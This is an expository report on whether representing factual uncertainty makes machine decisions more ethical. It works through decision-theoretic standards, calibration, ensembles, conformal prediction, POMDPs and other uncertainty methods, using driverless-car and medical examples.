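# Does representing uncertainty about outcomes make machine decisions more ethical?

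## The claim and the terms it needs

Automated decision systems are computer programs that turn data about a situation into a choice or a recommendation. A driverless car's software picks a speed from camera and radar readings. A medical classifier sorts scans into categories such as "tumour" and "no tumour", and a lending model predicts whether an applicant will repay. All of them have to produce an answer before anyone knows the outcome, and often before anyone knows the current facts, such as what a shape on the road or a shadow on a scan is.

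Engineers can handle uncertainty in two broad ways. They can have the system pick the most likely state or outcome and act as if it were certain, or they can have it keep an uncertainty estimate, which is any explicit output about what else might be true or might happen, such as a probability, a range or a set of possibilities. Some researchers hold that keeping the estimate is more ethical as well as more informative. *Toward Ethical AI Through Bayesian Uncertainty in Neural Question Answering* (2025) makes the connection in its title. (Bayesian methods attach probabilities to whatever a model leaves unknown.) The paper traces the idea to a newspaper interview with the machine-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio and to earlier work in particle physics, where such methods are routine. *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education* (2026) uses the example of a teacher who must decide whom to send to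 summer school, using software that predicts which students will fail their final exam. It argues that the software's average accuracy helps the teacher very little, and that the teacher needs to know how uncertain the prediction is for each student and should look more closely at those whose predictions are very uncertain.

Machine ethics is the field that tries to build moral reasoning into software. An exhaustive survey of systems built up to 2020, cited by Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023) in *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*, found that their designers had rarely dealt with the effect of uncertainty. Whether representing uncertainty about outcomes makes machine decisions more ethical is hard to say, partly because "uncertainty" and "more ethical" each have several meanings, and the answer changes with them.

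### Factual and moral uncertainty

Lundgren (2021), in *Ethical machine decisions and the input-selection problem*, distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty that get in the way of a moral decision. Factual uncertainty is not knowing what is the case or what an action will lead to, while moral uncertainty is not knowing which values or principles should guide the choice. He uses "machine decision" to mean the output of any input/output machine, so the term doesn't imply that the machine has a mind.

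*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) also separates uncertainty about facts from uncertainty about what is right. Its test case is whether to steal insulin for someone who needs it. Perhaps nobody knows whether the person will survive the night without the drug, or whether the owner has a second vial. A phone call might answer those factual questions, but it would not settle whether theft is ever an acceptable way to save a life.

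This report is about factual uncertainty. A car's software represents this kind of uncertainty when it assigns a probability to a pedestrian stepping off the kerb, and it can do so while following one fixed moral principle. Some researchers also propose making machines uncertain about values, but that is a separate idea with its own difficulties.

The line between factual and moral questions is not perfectly sharp. *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026), on software that changes its own behaviour while running, discusses a drone that monitors wildlife. How easily the drone disturbs the animals is clearly a factual question. What people living nearby expect of it is also a factual question, which a survey could answer, although it sounds like a question about values. How far their expectations ought to count is a moral question. How an abstract value such as respect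 for wildlife applies to a particular flight plan seems to be partly a factual question and partly a moral one.

### Known odds, unknown odds and surprises

Factual uncertainty can be mild or severe. Decision theorists speak of a decision "under risk" when the relevant probabilities are available, "under uncertainty" when they are missing or only partly available, and sometimes "under ignorance" when there is no probabilistic information at all.

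This vocabulary is awkward, because "risk" has other jobs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) distinguishes five common meanings: an unwanted event that may or may not happen, the cause of such an event, its probability, its probability multiplied by its severity, and the fact that someone is deciding with known probabilities. The useful one for comparing a machine's options is probability multiplied by severity, a usage that a 1975 study of nuclear reactor safety brought into risk analysis. An action usually has several possible outcomes, so one adds them up:

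expected harm of an action = sum, over its possible outcomes, of (probability of the outcome × harm of the outcome)

If an action has a 10% chance of causing 20 units of harm, a 5% chance of causing 60 units, and otherwise causes none, its expected harm is 2 + 3 = 5 units.

The formula needs probabilities, and exact ones are rare outside games with fair dice and coins. Hansson (2004) points out in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that people who treat a real decision as having known odds are choosing to simplify it. This is often sensible. An engineer can treat a component's failure rate as known if the component has a long, well-documented record of use. For a new type of component, there are only experts' estimates, which need continual updating. A classifier's output of "child, 1%" is also an estimate, and someone still has to find out how good it is.

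A system that lacks exact probabilities can use intervals or words instead. If a harm of 100 has a probability between 0.1 and 0.4, the expected harm is between 10 and 40. When the intervals for two actions overlap, it may be unclear which action is better. The software that Kolker and colleagues built accepts verbal estimates, using a scale that an analyst named Kent worked out for intelligence reports. On that scale, "almost certain" means 93%, give or take 6 points, and "probable" means 75%, give or take 12.

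Neither device helps with an outcome that nobody has thought of. Philosophers call this unawareness, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes three kinds. A possibility may never have occurred to people, they may know of it but fail to bring it to mind when they choose, or they may lack the concepts to frame it, as Neolithic farmers would have if they had wondered how their choices would affect the twenty-first century. A perception system has a similar limit if it can sort objects only into cars, cyclists and pedestrians. When a loose horse wanders onto the road, the system will divide all of its probability among those three labels. Lundgren counts uncertainty about what could be the case as a kind of factual uncertainty, along with uncertainty about what is the case, though he thinks it makes the decision harder. That seems right,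 and it means that a system can represent uncertainty in some detail and still omit the outcome that matters.

### Three senses of "better"

A standard example in the philosophy of uncertain choice comes from Frank Jackson (1991). Jill, a physician, has a patient with a minor skin complaint. Drug A will very likely relieve it but not cure it completely. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but Jill has no way of telling which is which.

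In one sense Jill ought to prescribe the cure, whichever drug that is. Derek Parfit called this the fact-relative sense, meaning what would be right if we knew all the morally relevant facts. In the evidence-relative sense, meaning what is right given the available evidence, she ought to prescribe drug A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry assigns +100 to a complete cure, +90 to partial relief and −100 to death, and makes B and C equally likely to be the cure. Weighted by probability, B and C each come to 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0, while A comes to 90. So the evidence favours A, the one drug that is certain not to be the best in fact. We would also blame Jill for prescribing B even if it turned out to be the cure.

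A standard similar to evidence-relative rightness judges an agent by what she believes, whether or not her evidence supports it. For example, a car's camera images might support a one-in-ten chance that someone is about to cross, while its software outputs one in a thousand. A speed that is sensible for one in a thousand is then right relative to the software's output but wrong relative to the evidence.

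In a third sense of "better", a decision is better if one could justify it to the people it affects. This is the central idea of contractualism, a family of moral theories on which the right rules are those that no one could reasonably reject. Contractualists disagree about when a person can object. On the *ex ante* view, people object beforehand, based on the prospects a rule gives them, while on the *ex post* view they object afterwards, based on what actually happened to them. For example, most of us accept small risks of a terrible accident for minor conveniences, so a rule that lets everyone drive through residential streets seems acceptable in advance, but the few people whom drivers eventually hit could object to it afterwards.

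Hansson has a related test, hypothetical retrospection, which Kolker and colleagues turned into a program. One imagines looking back on a choice from each possible outcome, including the bad ones, and asks whether it still looks defensible, given what one could know when making it. For example, someone who trades an apple for a coin toss that pays a holiday in Hawaii on heads can still defend the trade after getting tails and ending up with nothing. The test does not by itself require that the defence satisfy the person who came off worst, so it is weaker than what a contractualist would want.

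A decision can be good in one of these senses and bad in another, and the difference matters for machines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on risk gives an example. A single very heavy transport has to cross a bridge that has a 50% chance of falling unless it is reinforced. Those in charge decide not to reinforce it, and the bridge holds. The decision turned out well, since it saved the cost of the work and harmed nobody. But few people would call it right, because it was a terrible decision given the evidence at the time.

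The same entry compares exposing one person to a 0.9 probability of death with exposing each of a hundred people to a probability of 0.01. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 in the first case and 1.0 in the second, so if the evidence-relative standard is simply to minimise expected deaths, it requires exposing the one person. She can object that she must face a 90% chance of death so that each of the others can avoid a 1% chance, and none of the hundred could make as strong a complaint in advance. Whether or not her complaint should prevail, a calculation based only on total expected deaths doesn't take it into account.

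The relevant evidence for the claim therefore depends on what "better" means. A single crash or lucky escape provides very little evidence about whether a car's software made a good decision given the information it had. Over thousands of decisions, luck tends to even out, and choices that are good given accurate evidence should also lead to less harm, so an experiment that counts collisions or missed diagnoses is relevant to the claim. It is much less relevant to whether the people exposed to the risk could reasonably have objected to it.

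### The argument

The case for representing uncertainty can be set out as four premises and a conclusion.

1. What a machine ought to do depends on what might happen, not only on the likeliest outcome.
2. The machine's estimates of what might happen are accurate and complete enough.
3. Its decision rule weighs those possibilities rightly, including who bears the risk.
4. Abstention, hand-over and blame do not undo the gain.

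Therefore, representing uncertainty makes the machine's decisions ethically better.

"Better" here means better than the decisions the same machine would make by acting on its best guess. A machine could improve in this sense and still make worse decisions than a competent human driver or doctor.

Premise 1 is a claim about ethics, and Jackson's case strongly supports it. If drug B instead had a 51% chance of being the cure, a doctor who treated her best guess as certain would prescribe it, with a 49% chance of killing a patient with a skin complaint. On the numbers above, drug B is worth 0.51 × 100 − 0.49 × 100 = 2, against 90 for drug A. Some utilitarians would resist the premise because they judge a decision solely by its actual outcome. They might still want machines to estimate probabilities as a means to good outcomes, but they would have to say that the gamble on the bridge was right.

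Premise 2 requires the system's estimates to be accurate and complete enough. Probabilities are accurate if they are calibrated, meaning that events to which the system gives 10% happen about one time in ten. An estimate is complete if it leaves out no outcome that would change the choice, so the loose horse is a failure of completeness. What counts as "enough" depends on the decision. An estimate that is off by a factor of two may be harmless in a film recommendation and disastrous at a crossing, and a rough estimate might still improve on a best guess.

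Premise 3 is needed because probabilities alone don't determine a decision. Two cars with identical estimates could behave quite differently if their designers gave different weights to rare disasters, or to passengers relative to pedestrians. Lundgren thinks that how much uncertainty is acceptable in a given situation is an ethical question, though some philosophers would leave it to a general theory of rational choice.

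The last premise concerns the people and procedures around the machine. A system that represents its uncertainty can also abstain, meaning it declines to decide a case, usually so that a person decides instead. *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education* recommends a similar general policy, that AI systems should mostly avoid high-impact decisions when the uncertainty is significant. Whether students benefit depends on whether their teacher has time to look more closely and judges well. Representing uncertainty can also shift blame, because a stored estimate shows afterwards that the system had recorded the danger.

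The ethical premise, if true, applies to every machine, but the other three can be true of one system and false of another, or stop being true when the same system is used in a different town. So the argument could at most establish the conclusion for particular machines in particular settings. If one premise is only partly true, the benefit may be smaller but still exist.

### A running example

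An invented example shows how the premises interact. A driverless car has another vehicle close behind it when its cameras detect a small object in the lane ahead. The perception software gives a 99% probability that the object is a bag and a 1% probability that it is a child. The planner, the software that chooses the car's path and speed, has three options. The numbers are made up, and the harms are on an arbitrary scale.

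| Action | If the object is a bag (99%) | If the object is a child (1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | no harm | harm 100 |
| Slow gently | no harm | harm 40 |
| Brake hard | 30% chance of a rear-end injury of harm 5 | child unharmed; 30% chance of a rear-end injury of harm 5 |

The best guess is that the object is a bag. The table contains two kinds of factual uncertainty. The object is already either a bag or a child, and the software has to find out which. But when the planner has to choose, it is not yet settled whether the driver behind will react in time.

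The example is much simpler than real driving. It assumes the 1% is correct, although a real classifier might give that figure to objects that turn out to be children 5% of the time. It allows the object to be only one of two things, so it cannot be a dog or a bag with a brick in it. It puts harm to the child and harm to the people in the two vehicles on one scale, which implies that enough sore necks would be as bad as an injured child. It also leaves out that the passengers chose to get into the car, whereas the child, if there is one, agreed to nothing.

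## How machines represent what might happen

Probabilities like the 99% and 1% in the running example usually come from a neural network, a program that learns from labelled examples by adjusting a very large number of internal values called weights. How reliable these probabilities are depends on how engineers produced them. Some methods for representing uncertainty don't produce probabilities.

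### Class probabilities and calibration

A classifier takes in an image and computes a raw score for each category on its list. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of category k = exp(score of k) ÷ sum, over all categories j, of exp(score of j)

If "bag" scores 4.6 and "child" scores 0, the exponentials are about 99.5 and 1, so the bag gets 99% and the child 1%. The outputs are always positive and always add up to 1, so they look like probabilities whether or not they match what happens. *Navigating uncertainty* (Cooke, Lingam and colleagues, 2026), an overview of how people and automated vehicles deal with uncertainty, reports that such networks tend to be overconfident. Softmax also has no way to express "none of these", which is why the loose horse has to be classified as a car, a cyclist or a pedestrian. And it doesn't distinguish between reasons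 for doubt. A 50–50 output might come from a half-hidden object or from a type of object missing from the training images.

A single outcome can't show whether a probability was right, because a child in the road is compatible with an estimate of 1% as well as with one of 60%. Testers therefore pool many predictions to check calibration, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE, which *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) traces to work by Naeini and colleagues in 2015. Testers sort the predictions into bins by their stated probability, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and compare the average prediction in each bin with the observed frequency:

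ECE = sum, over bins b, of (n_b ÷ N) × |observed frequency in b − average predicted probability in b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in the bin and N is the total. Suppose a classifier makes 1,000 predictions. On 800 of them, its average confidence is 95% but it is right 90% of the time. On the other 200, its average confidence is 60% and it is right 60% of the time. Its ECE is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.04.

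Looking at each bin separately is often more informative. *EGT* (2026) does this for software that predicts whether a robot will manage to follow a given path. In the lowest bin, the average predicted chance of success was 6.6%, but the robot succeeded 21.3% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate ran from 12.9% to 33.1%, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap. Underestimating success in this way makes a robot too timid. When the software predicted certain success, it slightly overestimated the robot's chances.

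A classifier can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) and still judge danger badly. If 1% of the objects on a road are children, a classifier that gives "child, 1%" to every object has an ECE of zero, yet it cannot tell a child from a bag. Errors about rare dangers also barely affect ECE. If objects with a 1% estimate turn out to be children 5% of the time, the gap between the estimate and the actual rate is only 0.04, although the danger is five times as great as estimated. Many versions of ECE count only the most likely category, so when there are more than two categories, they leave out the small estimate for "child".

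Engineers can often reduce calibration error after training without changing the weights. They use a separate set of labelled cases to adjust the output scores so that the probabilities better match the observed frequencies. This changes the classifier's confidence but doesn't help it recognise anything new.

### Several networks instead of one

In a Bayesian neural network the weights themselves are uncertain. Each weight has a probability distribution over the values that fit the training data, and the prediction is an average over all the networks that those values could form:

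p(outcome | input, data) = ∫ p(outcome | input, weights) × p(weights | data) d(weights)

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a large network, so engineers approximate it with a limited number of networks. In dropout sampling, which Gal and Ghahramani introduced in 2016, the software runs one network on the same image many times, switching off a different random part of the network each time. In a deep ensemble, which Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed in 2017, engineers train several networks on the same data from different random starting points. With either method, one image yields several lists of probabilities, which may differ.

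Researchers use the disagreement to separate two kinds of factual uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the world or noise in the data, and epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model hasn't learned. A pedestrian who hasn't decided whether to cross creates aleatoric uncertainty, while a type of mobility scooter that wasn't in the training images creates epistemic uncertainty. More training data would reduce the uncertainty about the scooter but not about the pedestrian.

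To put numbers on the two kinds, researchers use entropy, a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is:

H(p) = − sum, over categories k, of p_k × log₂(p_k)

With two categories, entropy runs from 0 bits, when one of them is certain, to 1 bit, when they are equally likely. For an ensemble the split is:

- total uncertainty = entropy of the members' average probabilities
- aleatoric part = average of the members' own entropies
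- epistemic part = total − aleatoric part

Suppose three ensemble members look at the object in the lane.

| | Probability of child | Probability of bag | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.141 |
| Member B | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.469 |
| Member C | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.999 |
| Average probabilities | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.722 |

The total is 0.722 bits. The members' entropies average (0.141 + 0.469 + 0.999) ÷ 3 = 0.536 bits, which is the aleatoric part. The remaining 0.186 bits, about a quarter of the total, is the epistemic part. If all three members had given the child a probability of 20%, the total would still be 0.722 bits, but all of it would be aleatoric. In both cases every member rates a bag as more likely than a child, so a planner that received only the best guess would get "bag" both times, just as it would if the object were certainly a bag.

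The split has limits that matter for ethics. Entropy doesn't measure harm, so doubt between a child and a bag counts the same as doubt between a paper bag and a plastic one. Members of an ensemble can also make the same mistake. If no horses appeared in their training data, all three may confidently classify a horse as a cyclist, and the epistemic part will be close to zero when it should be large. Aleatoric uncertainty, which textbooks call irreducible, is irreducible only relative to the data at hand. A blurred shape may become clear once the car is ten metres closer.

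Uncertainty about position can be split in a similar way, using spreads in metres. In *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction*, Chugh and Dorn (2026) use three seconds of highway traffic to predict the next five. Each of their networks outputs an average and a variance for a vehicle's acceleration and rate of turning. The software draws samples from these and runs each through a simple physical model of a car's motion, producing a bundle of possible paths for each network. The average spread within the bundles is the aleatoric uncertainty, the spread between the bundles' centres is the epistemic uncertainty, and the two add up to the total.

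However, *Mimir* (2025), a paper on a planner for driverless cars, notes that training several models greatly increases the resources needed to deploy an ensemble. Splitting the uncertainty also does not make the estimates accurate. Chugh and Dorn say that their estimates may not be calibrated, so they add a step to calibrate them.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction goes further by turning the output of any model into a set of answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability. *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (2026) describes the most common version.

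1. Train a model, and set aside n labelled cases that it has not seen.
2. Give each of these cases a score that is high when the true answer fits the model's output badly. For a classifier, the score can be 1 minus the probability of the true category.
3. Choose a tolerable error rate α. Calculate k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up, and take the k-th smallest score as the threshold.
4. For a new case, output every answer whose score does not exceed the threshold.

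With 99 cases set aside and α = 0.1, k is 90. If the 90th smallest score is 0.97, the set will contain every category with a probability of at least 3%. The guarantee is:

P(the true answer is in the set) ≥ 1 − α

The proof assumes that the new case is like the old ones. Its score is then equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 scores, so it falls among the k lowest with a probability of at least k ÷ (n + 1), which is at least 1 − α. This holds even for a very inaccurate model, although its sets will be very large.

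The guarantee depends on new cases being like the old ones. This condition is called exchangeability, which *Conformal Prediction for Time-Dependent PDEs* (2026) defines as the cases having the same joint distribution in any order. If engineers set the threshold with data from sunny days in one city and then sell the car in another, the guarantee may fail, although corrections exist for some known differences.

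The guarantee is also an average over all cases. In *Conformal Coverage Guarantees for Any Video Temporal Grounder* (2026), which studies software that finds moments in videos, the sets contained the true answer 87.9% of the time overall but only 75.2% of the time in one subgroup. Such a gap would be worrying if the subgroups were groups of people.

Because the guarantee holds only on average, a set can also omit rare dangers. In the running example the child has a probability of 1%, below the 3% cut-off, so the set contains only the bag. This set gives a planner no more information about the child than the best guess would. Engineers could choose a much smaller α, but α = 0.001 requires at least 999 cases. With fewer, the threshold is undefined and the set has to include everything.

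Searching over many paths creates another complication. Suppose a planner examines 100 candidate paths, each with a 10% chance that the true motion falls outside the predicted region. The path that looks safest may well look that way only because its prediction is wrong. *JEPA-Shield* (2026) states that its guarantee does not hold simultaneously for all the candidates the planner examines. The guarantee applies to the selected path only under an additional assumption.

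A valid set can also be too large to use. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) applied the method to nearly 50,000 recorded paths, using a crude predictor in which every vehicle keeps its speed and heading. The radius of the region around the predicted position grew from about 1 metre after half a second to about 27 metres after six seconds. The region contained a vehicle that turned instead of going straight as predicted, but a circle of that size could cover an entire junction.

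Part of the trouble is that one region has to cover different possibilities, such as turning left and going straight, along with the empty ground between them. In *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty*, Zhang and Alanwar (2026) instead build a set from separate boxes, one for each branch of the prediction, and keep the guarantee. The sides of their boxes are a third to half as long as those of a standard conformal region. Cooke and colleagues wrote that conformal methods for driving had yet to handle predictions with several branches, which already seems out of date.

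### Where other road users might go

Path predictors take the recent positions of nearby vehicles and pedestrians, often with a map, and produce a probability distribution over where each will be in the next few seconds. Cooke and colleagues describe a junction where an automated car meets two human drivers. One may turn left or go straight on, and the other may give way or turn left. Researchers call each of these manoeuvres a mode. Within each mode, a driver can still go a little faster or steer a little wider.

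The simplest predictors output one typical path for each mode, with a probability attached, and ignore the variation within modes. Others describe that variation with a mixture of Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions:

p(position) = sum, over modes k, of π_k × N(position; μ_k, Σ_k)

Here π_k is the probability of mode k, μ_k is its central position, and Σ_k sets the size and tilt of an ellipse around it. The formula gives every mode a bell shape, which may be wrong, for example where a wall stops people from straying to one side. Normalising flows avoid this restriction by learning a reversible transformation between a bell curve and a distribution of almost any shape. Other predictors only generate sample paths and leave the planner to work out how likely each one is.

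These formats are all hard to use for crowds, because the number of joint possibilities multiplies with each person added. Two drivers with two modes each have four joint possibilities, but twenty pedestrians with two modes each have more than a million. A predictor can avoid this growth by treating each person separately, but then it cannot represent that one driver will wait only if the other goes.

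### How well calibrated path predictors are

There is surprisingly little evidence on whether predictors' probabilities are accurate. According to *AeroCast* (2026), researchers judge most predictors that output several possible paths only indirectly, by how diverse the paths are or how close the best one comes to the real path. A predictor can do very well on a best-of-six test even if it gives the right path a probability of 1%. On the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a very large collection of urban driving scenes, the official ranking metric is mean average precision, which *Mode-as-Sequence* (2026) uses partly to measure calibration. But average precision depends only on how the predictions rank by confidence, so halving every probability would not change the score.

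*Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* (Cheraghi Pouria, Golchoubian and Driggs-Campbell, 2026) measured the calibration of four designs of pedestrian predictor on recordings of four places. Each predictor outputs ellipses. If the distributions are right, the ellipse at one standard deviation should contain the pedestrian 39% of the time, at two 86%, and at three 99%. With standard training, the actual and expected percentages differed by an average of 7.3 to 22.8 percentage points over 100 such levels.

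The ellipses were sometimes too small and sometimes too large. In one scene, a predictor's 99% ellipse contained the pedestrian only about 82% of the time, while in another, the same design's 39% ellipse did so 67% of the time. Accuracy didn't guarantee good calibration, since the design with the smallest position error in the first scene had the worst calibration there. Much of the miscalibration seems fixable. When Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues penalized it during training, it shrank in 15 of 16 comparisons, sometimes by more than two thirds, though the errors were generally larger when they tested a predictor on a place it hadn't trained on.

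A planner ultimately needs the probability that its own path will lead to a collision, and *CoSel* (2026) measured how well calibrated such estimates were in two simulated towns. The components were well calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of at most 0.038 for whether a detected object exists and at most 0.013 for the probabilities of modes. The ECE was higher for the risk of a path, between 0.073 and 0.079. Mid-range estimates were too high, and paths with a predicted risk of 0.65 hit another road user 46% of the time. But some paths with a predicted risk of zero also hit someone, 7.1% of them when the car used only its own detections and 2.9% when it also received detections from roadside sensors.

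These were test paths at constant speed, so 7.1% is not a crash rate. Still, the result shows that a single average such as ECE can hide the difference between an overestimate, which may cause a delay of a few seconds, and a false zero, which removes any reason to slow down.

### Beliefs about hidden states

A planner can also represent things that no sensor will ever show directly, such as another driver's intention. The standard framework is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Its designer has to supply the possible states of the world, the available actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, the probability of each observation in each state, and a score for the results. The software then keeps a belief, meaning a probability for every state, and updates it after each action and observation:

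new belief in s′ ∝ P(observation | s′) × sum, over old states s, of P(s′ | s, action) × old belief in s

Suppose the software estimates a 10% probability that a pedestrian intends to cross. She then turns her head towards the road. 80% of people who intend to cross do this, as do 20% of those who don't. If her intention hasn't changed, the updated probability that she intends to cross is (0.8 × 0.1) ÷ (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 0.31.

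Unlike the other methods here, POMDPs can express the value of finding out more. A car can slow down partly to see what the pedestrian does next, much as a phone call might settle the factual questions in the insulin case. But a POMDP cannot express a state that its designer left out. Exact solutions are also infeasible for almost any realistic environment, as Cooke and colleagues point out, so engineers simplify.

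*Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* (2026), for example, applies this kind of updating only to whether a driver means to change lanes. *DriveMind* (2026) keeps several hypotheses and reweights them as new camera frames arrive. This raised its score on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives, from 78.2 to 81.0. The gain is modest, but other road users in NAVSIM don't react to the car, which limits how much tracking beliefs can help a planner.

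### Reachable sets

Reachability analysis computes all the places an object could reach by a given time, based on where it might be now and how fast it can move or turn, without using probabilities. If a pedestrian can't run faster than 3 metres per second, two seconds from now she will be within 6 metres of where she is standing. A car that stays out of that circle for two seconds cannot hit her in that time, provided her assumed top speed is right.

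Real sets have awkward shapes, so software often encloses them in zonotopes, which are symmetrical shapes of the form

{ c + Gβ : every entry of β lies between −1 and 1 }

where c is the centre and each column of the matrix G is a direction in which the shape extends. Two perpendicular columns give a rectangle, and further columns in other directions add further sides. The attraction is that calculating how such a shape moves and grows takes only simple arithmetic.

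A reachable set includes both the pedestrian who keeps walking along the pavement and the one who suddenly turns and runs into traffic, and both count equally. When the prediction extends a few seconds ahead, the sets for several pedestrians can fill the whole street, leaving a car that must avoid them all unable to move. The bounds on movement are also assumptions, and a teenager on an electric scooter may exceed a bound that seemed generous for someone on foot.

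Some methods combine bounds with probabilities. Zhang and Alanwar propose one that represents the choice of manoeuvre, a bounded drift within that manoeuvre, and Gaussian noise as three separate parts of one shape. Because the drift is the same at every future moment, observing where a pedestrian goes narrows the prediction of where they will be later. After eight observations, the predicted spread had shrunk by 23.6%, compared with 3.6% for a Gaussian mixture of the same size.

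### Imprecise probabilities, Dempster–Shafer theory and fuzzy logic

A single probability can suggest more knowledge than anyone has. The three ensemble members' probabilities for a child were 2%, 10% and 48%, and their average of 20% doesn't show how far apart they were. An imprecise probability would keep the range, from 2% to 48%. Formally, it is a set of probability distributions, which gives every event a lower and an upper probability. The lower probability of a child is 1 minus the upper probability of a bag, so "at least 2% child" means the same as "at most 98% bag".

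A range doesn't show which of its values are more plausible, and it can leave two actions unranked when their ranges of expected harm overlap. Someone also has to justify its end points, which are themselves precise numbers.

Unlike softmax, Dempster–Shafer theory lets a system assign weight to a group of possibilities without dividing it among them. The software might put 0.70 on "bag", 0.05 on "child" and 0.25 on "bag or child, can't tell". The belief in an event is the total weight on possibilities that guarantee it, and its plausibility is the total weight on possibilities compatible with it. For the child, belief is 0.05 and plausibility is 0.05 + 0.25 = 0.30.

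The theory also has a rule for merging independent sources, which multiplies their weights, discards the contradictory combinations and rescales the rest. It can give badly wrong results when sources conflict. In a road version of a counterexample by Lotfi Zadeh, a camera gives 99% to "dog" and 1% to "bag", while a radar gives 99% to "child" and 1% to "bag". "Bag" is the only option to which both sources give any weight, so the rule assigns it 100%.

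Fuzzy logic, which Zadeh developed in the 1960s, represents vagueness. A fuzzy set's membership function gives each thing a degree of membership between 0 and 1. For example, a patient with a temperature of 38 °C might belong to the set "feverish" to degree 0.6. The temperature is known exactly, but the word "feverish" has no sharp boundary, so the 0.6 is a degree of membership and not a 60% chance of fever.

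*A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (Dyoub and Lisi, 2025) uses fuzzy logic to assess ethical risk, with a medical dilemma as the test case. The software turns measured inputs into degrees of membership, applies if-then rules written by human experts, merges the results, and converts them into one number, the level of ethical risk. Dyoub and Lisi argue that fuzzy rules suit moral concepts because those concepts have no clear boundaries. They may be right, but the resulting number is not a probability multiplied by a severity. Nobody can check its calibration, because a degree of 0.6 is not an estimate of how often something happens.

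### Driving models trained end to end

Many of the methods above assume that a vehicle has separate programs for perception, prediction and planning, each of which can pass its uncertainty to the next. An end-to-end model instead learns the whole task together, from camera images to the car's path. Most such models do not provide usable uncertainty estimates unless researchers add or extract them. In *SUPER-AD*, Ryu, Yu and colleagues (2025) call current systems "fundamentally uncertainty-blind" because their planners treat the output of perception as fully reliable.

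Their remedy is an overhead map of the road that records doubt. For each small patch of ground, the network outputs a distribution of scores instead of a single score, and the software averages over samples to get the probability p that the patch is drivable. It then uses the entropy H of that probability to pull uncertain patches towards the middle:

safety score = p × (1 − H) + 0.5 × H

A patch with p = 0.9 has an entropy of 0.47 and gets a score of 0.71. The planner weighs each candidate path by the lowest score along it. The formula also raises low values of p, so a patch with p = 0.1 gets 0.29, although the planner separately discards paths that cross ground it classes as non-drivable. On difficult NAVSIM scenes, adding uncertainty to the map raised the driving score from 66.6 to 69.2. The method covers only aleatoric uncertainty. Ryu and colleagues leave uncertainty about the model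 itself to future work.

Other end-to-end models contain a probability distribution but don't use it. *Greedy Decoding Hides Good Plans* (2026) studies vision-language models, which process images and text together and can write out a path piece by piece. The models learn a distribution over many paths, but the software normally builds just one by choosing the most likely piece at each step. In three models, a stationary car often failed to move when it should have, even though the distribution included paths in which it moved. Sampling several paths and having a second program rank them can recover the better plans.

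Calculating expected harm requires the probabilities of what will happen if the car takes a given path. A distribution over the car's own paths does not provide them. A model that assigns 70% to driving on and 30% to stopping has not estimated the probability that someone will step into the road. The 30% could reflect a hazard, or drivers in the training data could have often stopped at that place for some other reason.

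Uncertainty among a model's candidate paths may be useful as a warning sign. *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) presents a model that can generate any number of candidate paths for the same scene. A simple rule based on the uncertainty among them raised the model's driving score in simulation by 1.7%.

Many recent models for robots that follow spoken or written instructions produce movements by methods that yield no explicit probabilities. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) therefore estimates uncertainty by making small changes to a model's weights and measuring how far the resulting movements disagree. Even when probabilities are available, how engineers summarise them matters. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments*, found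 that uncertainty can stay low for most of a robot's failed attempt and spike only briefly as things start to go wrong. Averaging over the whole attempt can hide the spike, so they take the highest value within a sliding time window.

Driving benchmarks give developers little reason to work on any of this. As *S2Planner* (2026) sets out, NAVSIM takes the one path that a planner proposes, simulates four seconds of driving and calculates

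score = NC × DAC × (5 × EP + 5 × TTC + 2 × C) ÷ 12

where NC stands for avoiding at-fault collisions, DAC for staying on the drivable area, EP for progress, TTC for time to collision and C for comfort. Calibration does not appear in the formula. If two planners propose the same path, they get the same score, even if one of them gave that path a probability of 95% and the other chose it almost at random.

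## What is lost when a machine acts on its single best guess

### What the drug case proves

According to Premise 1, what a machine ought to do depends on what might happen, not only on the most likely outcome. The best-known argument for this is the case of Jill and the three drugs, which Jackson published in 1991 in *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection*. In *The "Prospective View" of Obligation*, Smith also credits a 1980 book by Donald Regan. She presents the case as an objection to the Objective View, according to which people ought to do whatever would in fact turn out best. If that view were right, it would be wrong for Jill to prescribe drug A, and she would know this when she prescribed it.

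The case also rules out the rule that Jill should choose the drug most likely to be the best one. Drug A has no chance of being the best, while B and C each have a 50% chance, so this rule would always make her gamble with the patient's life.

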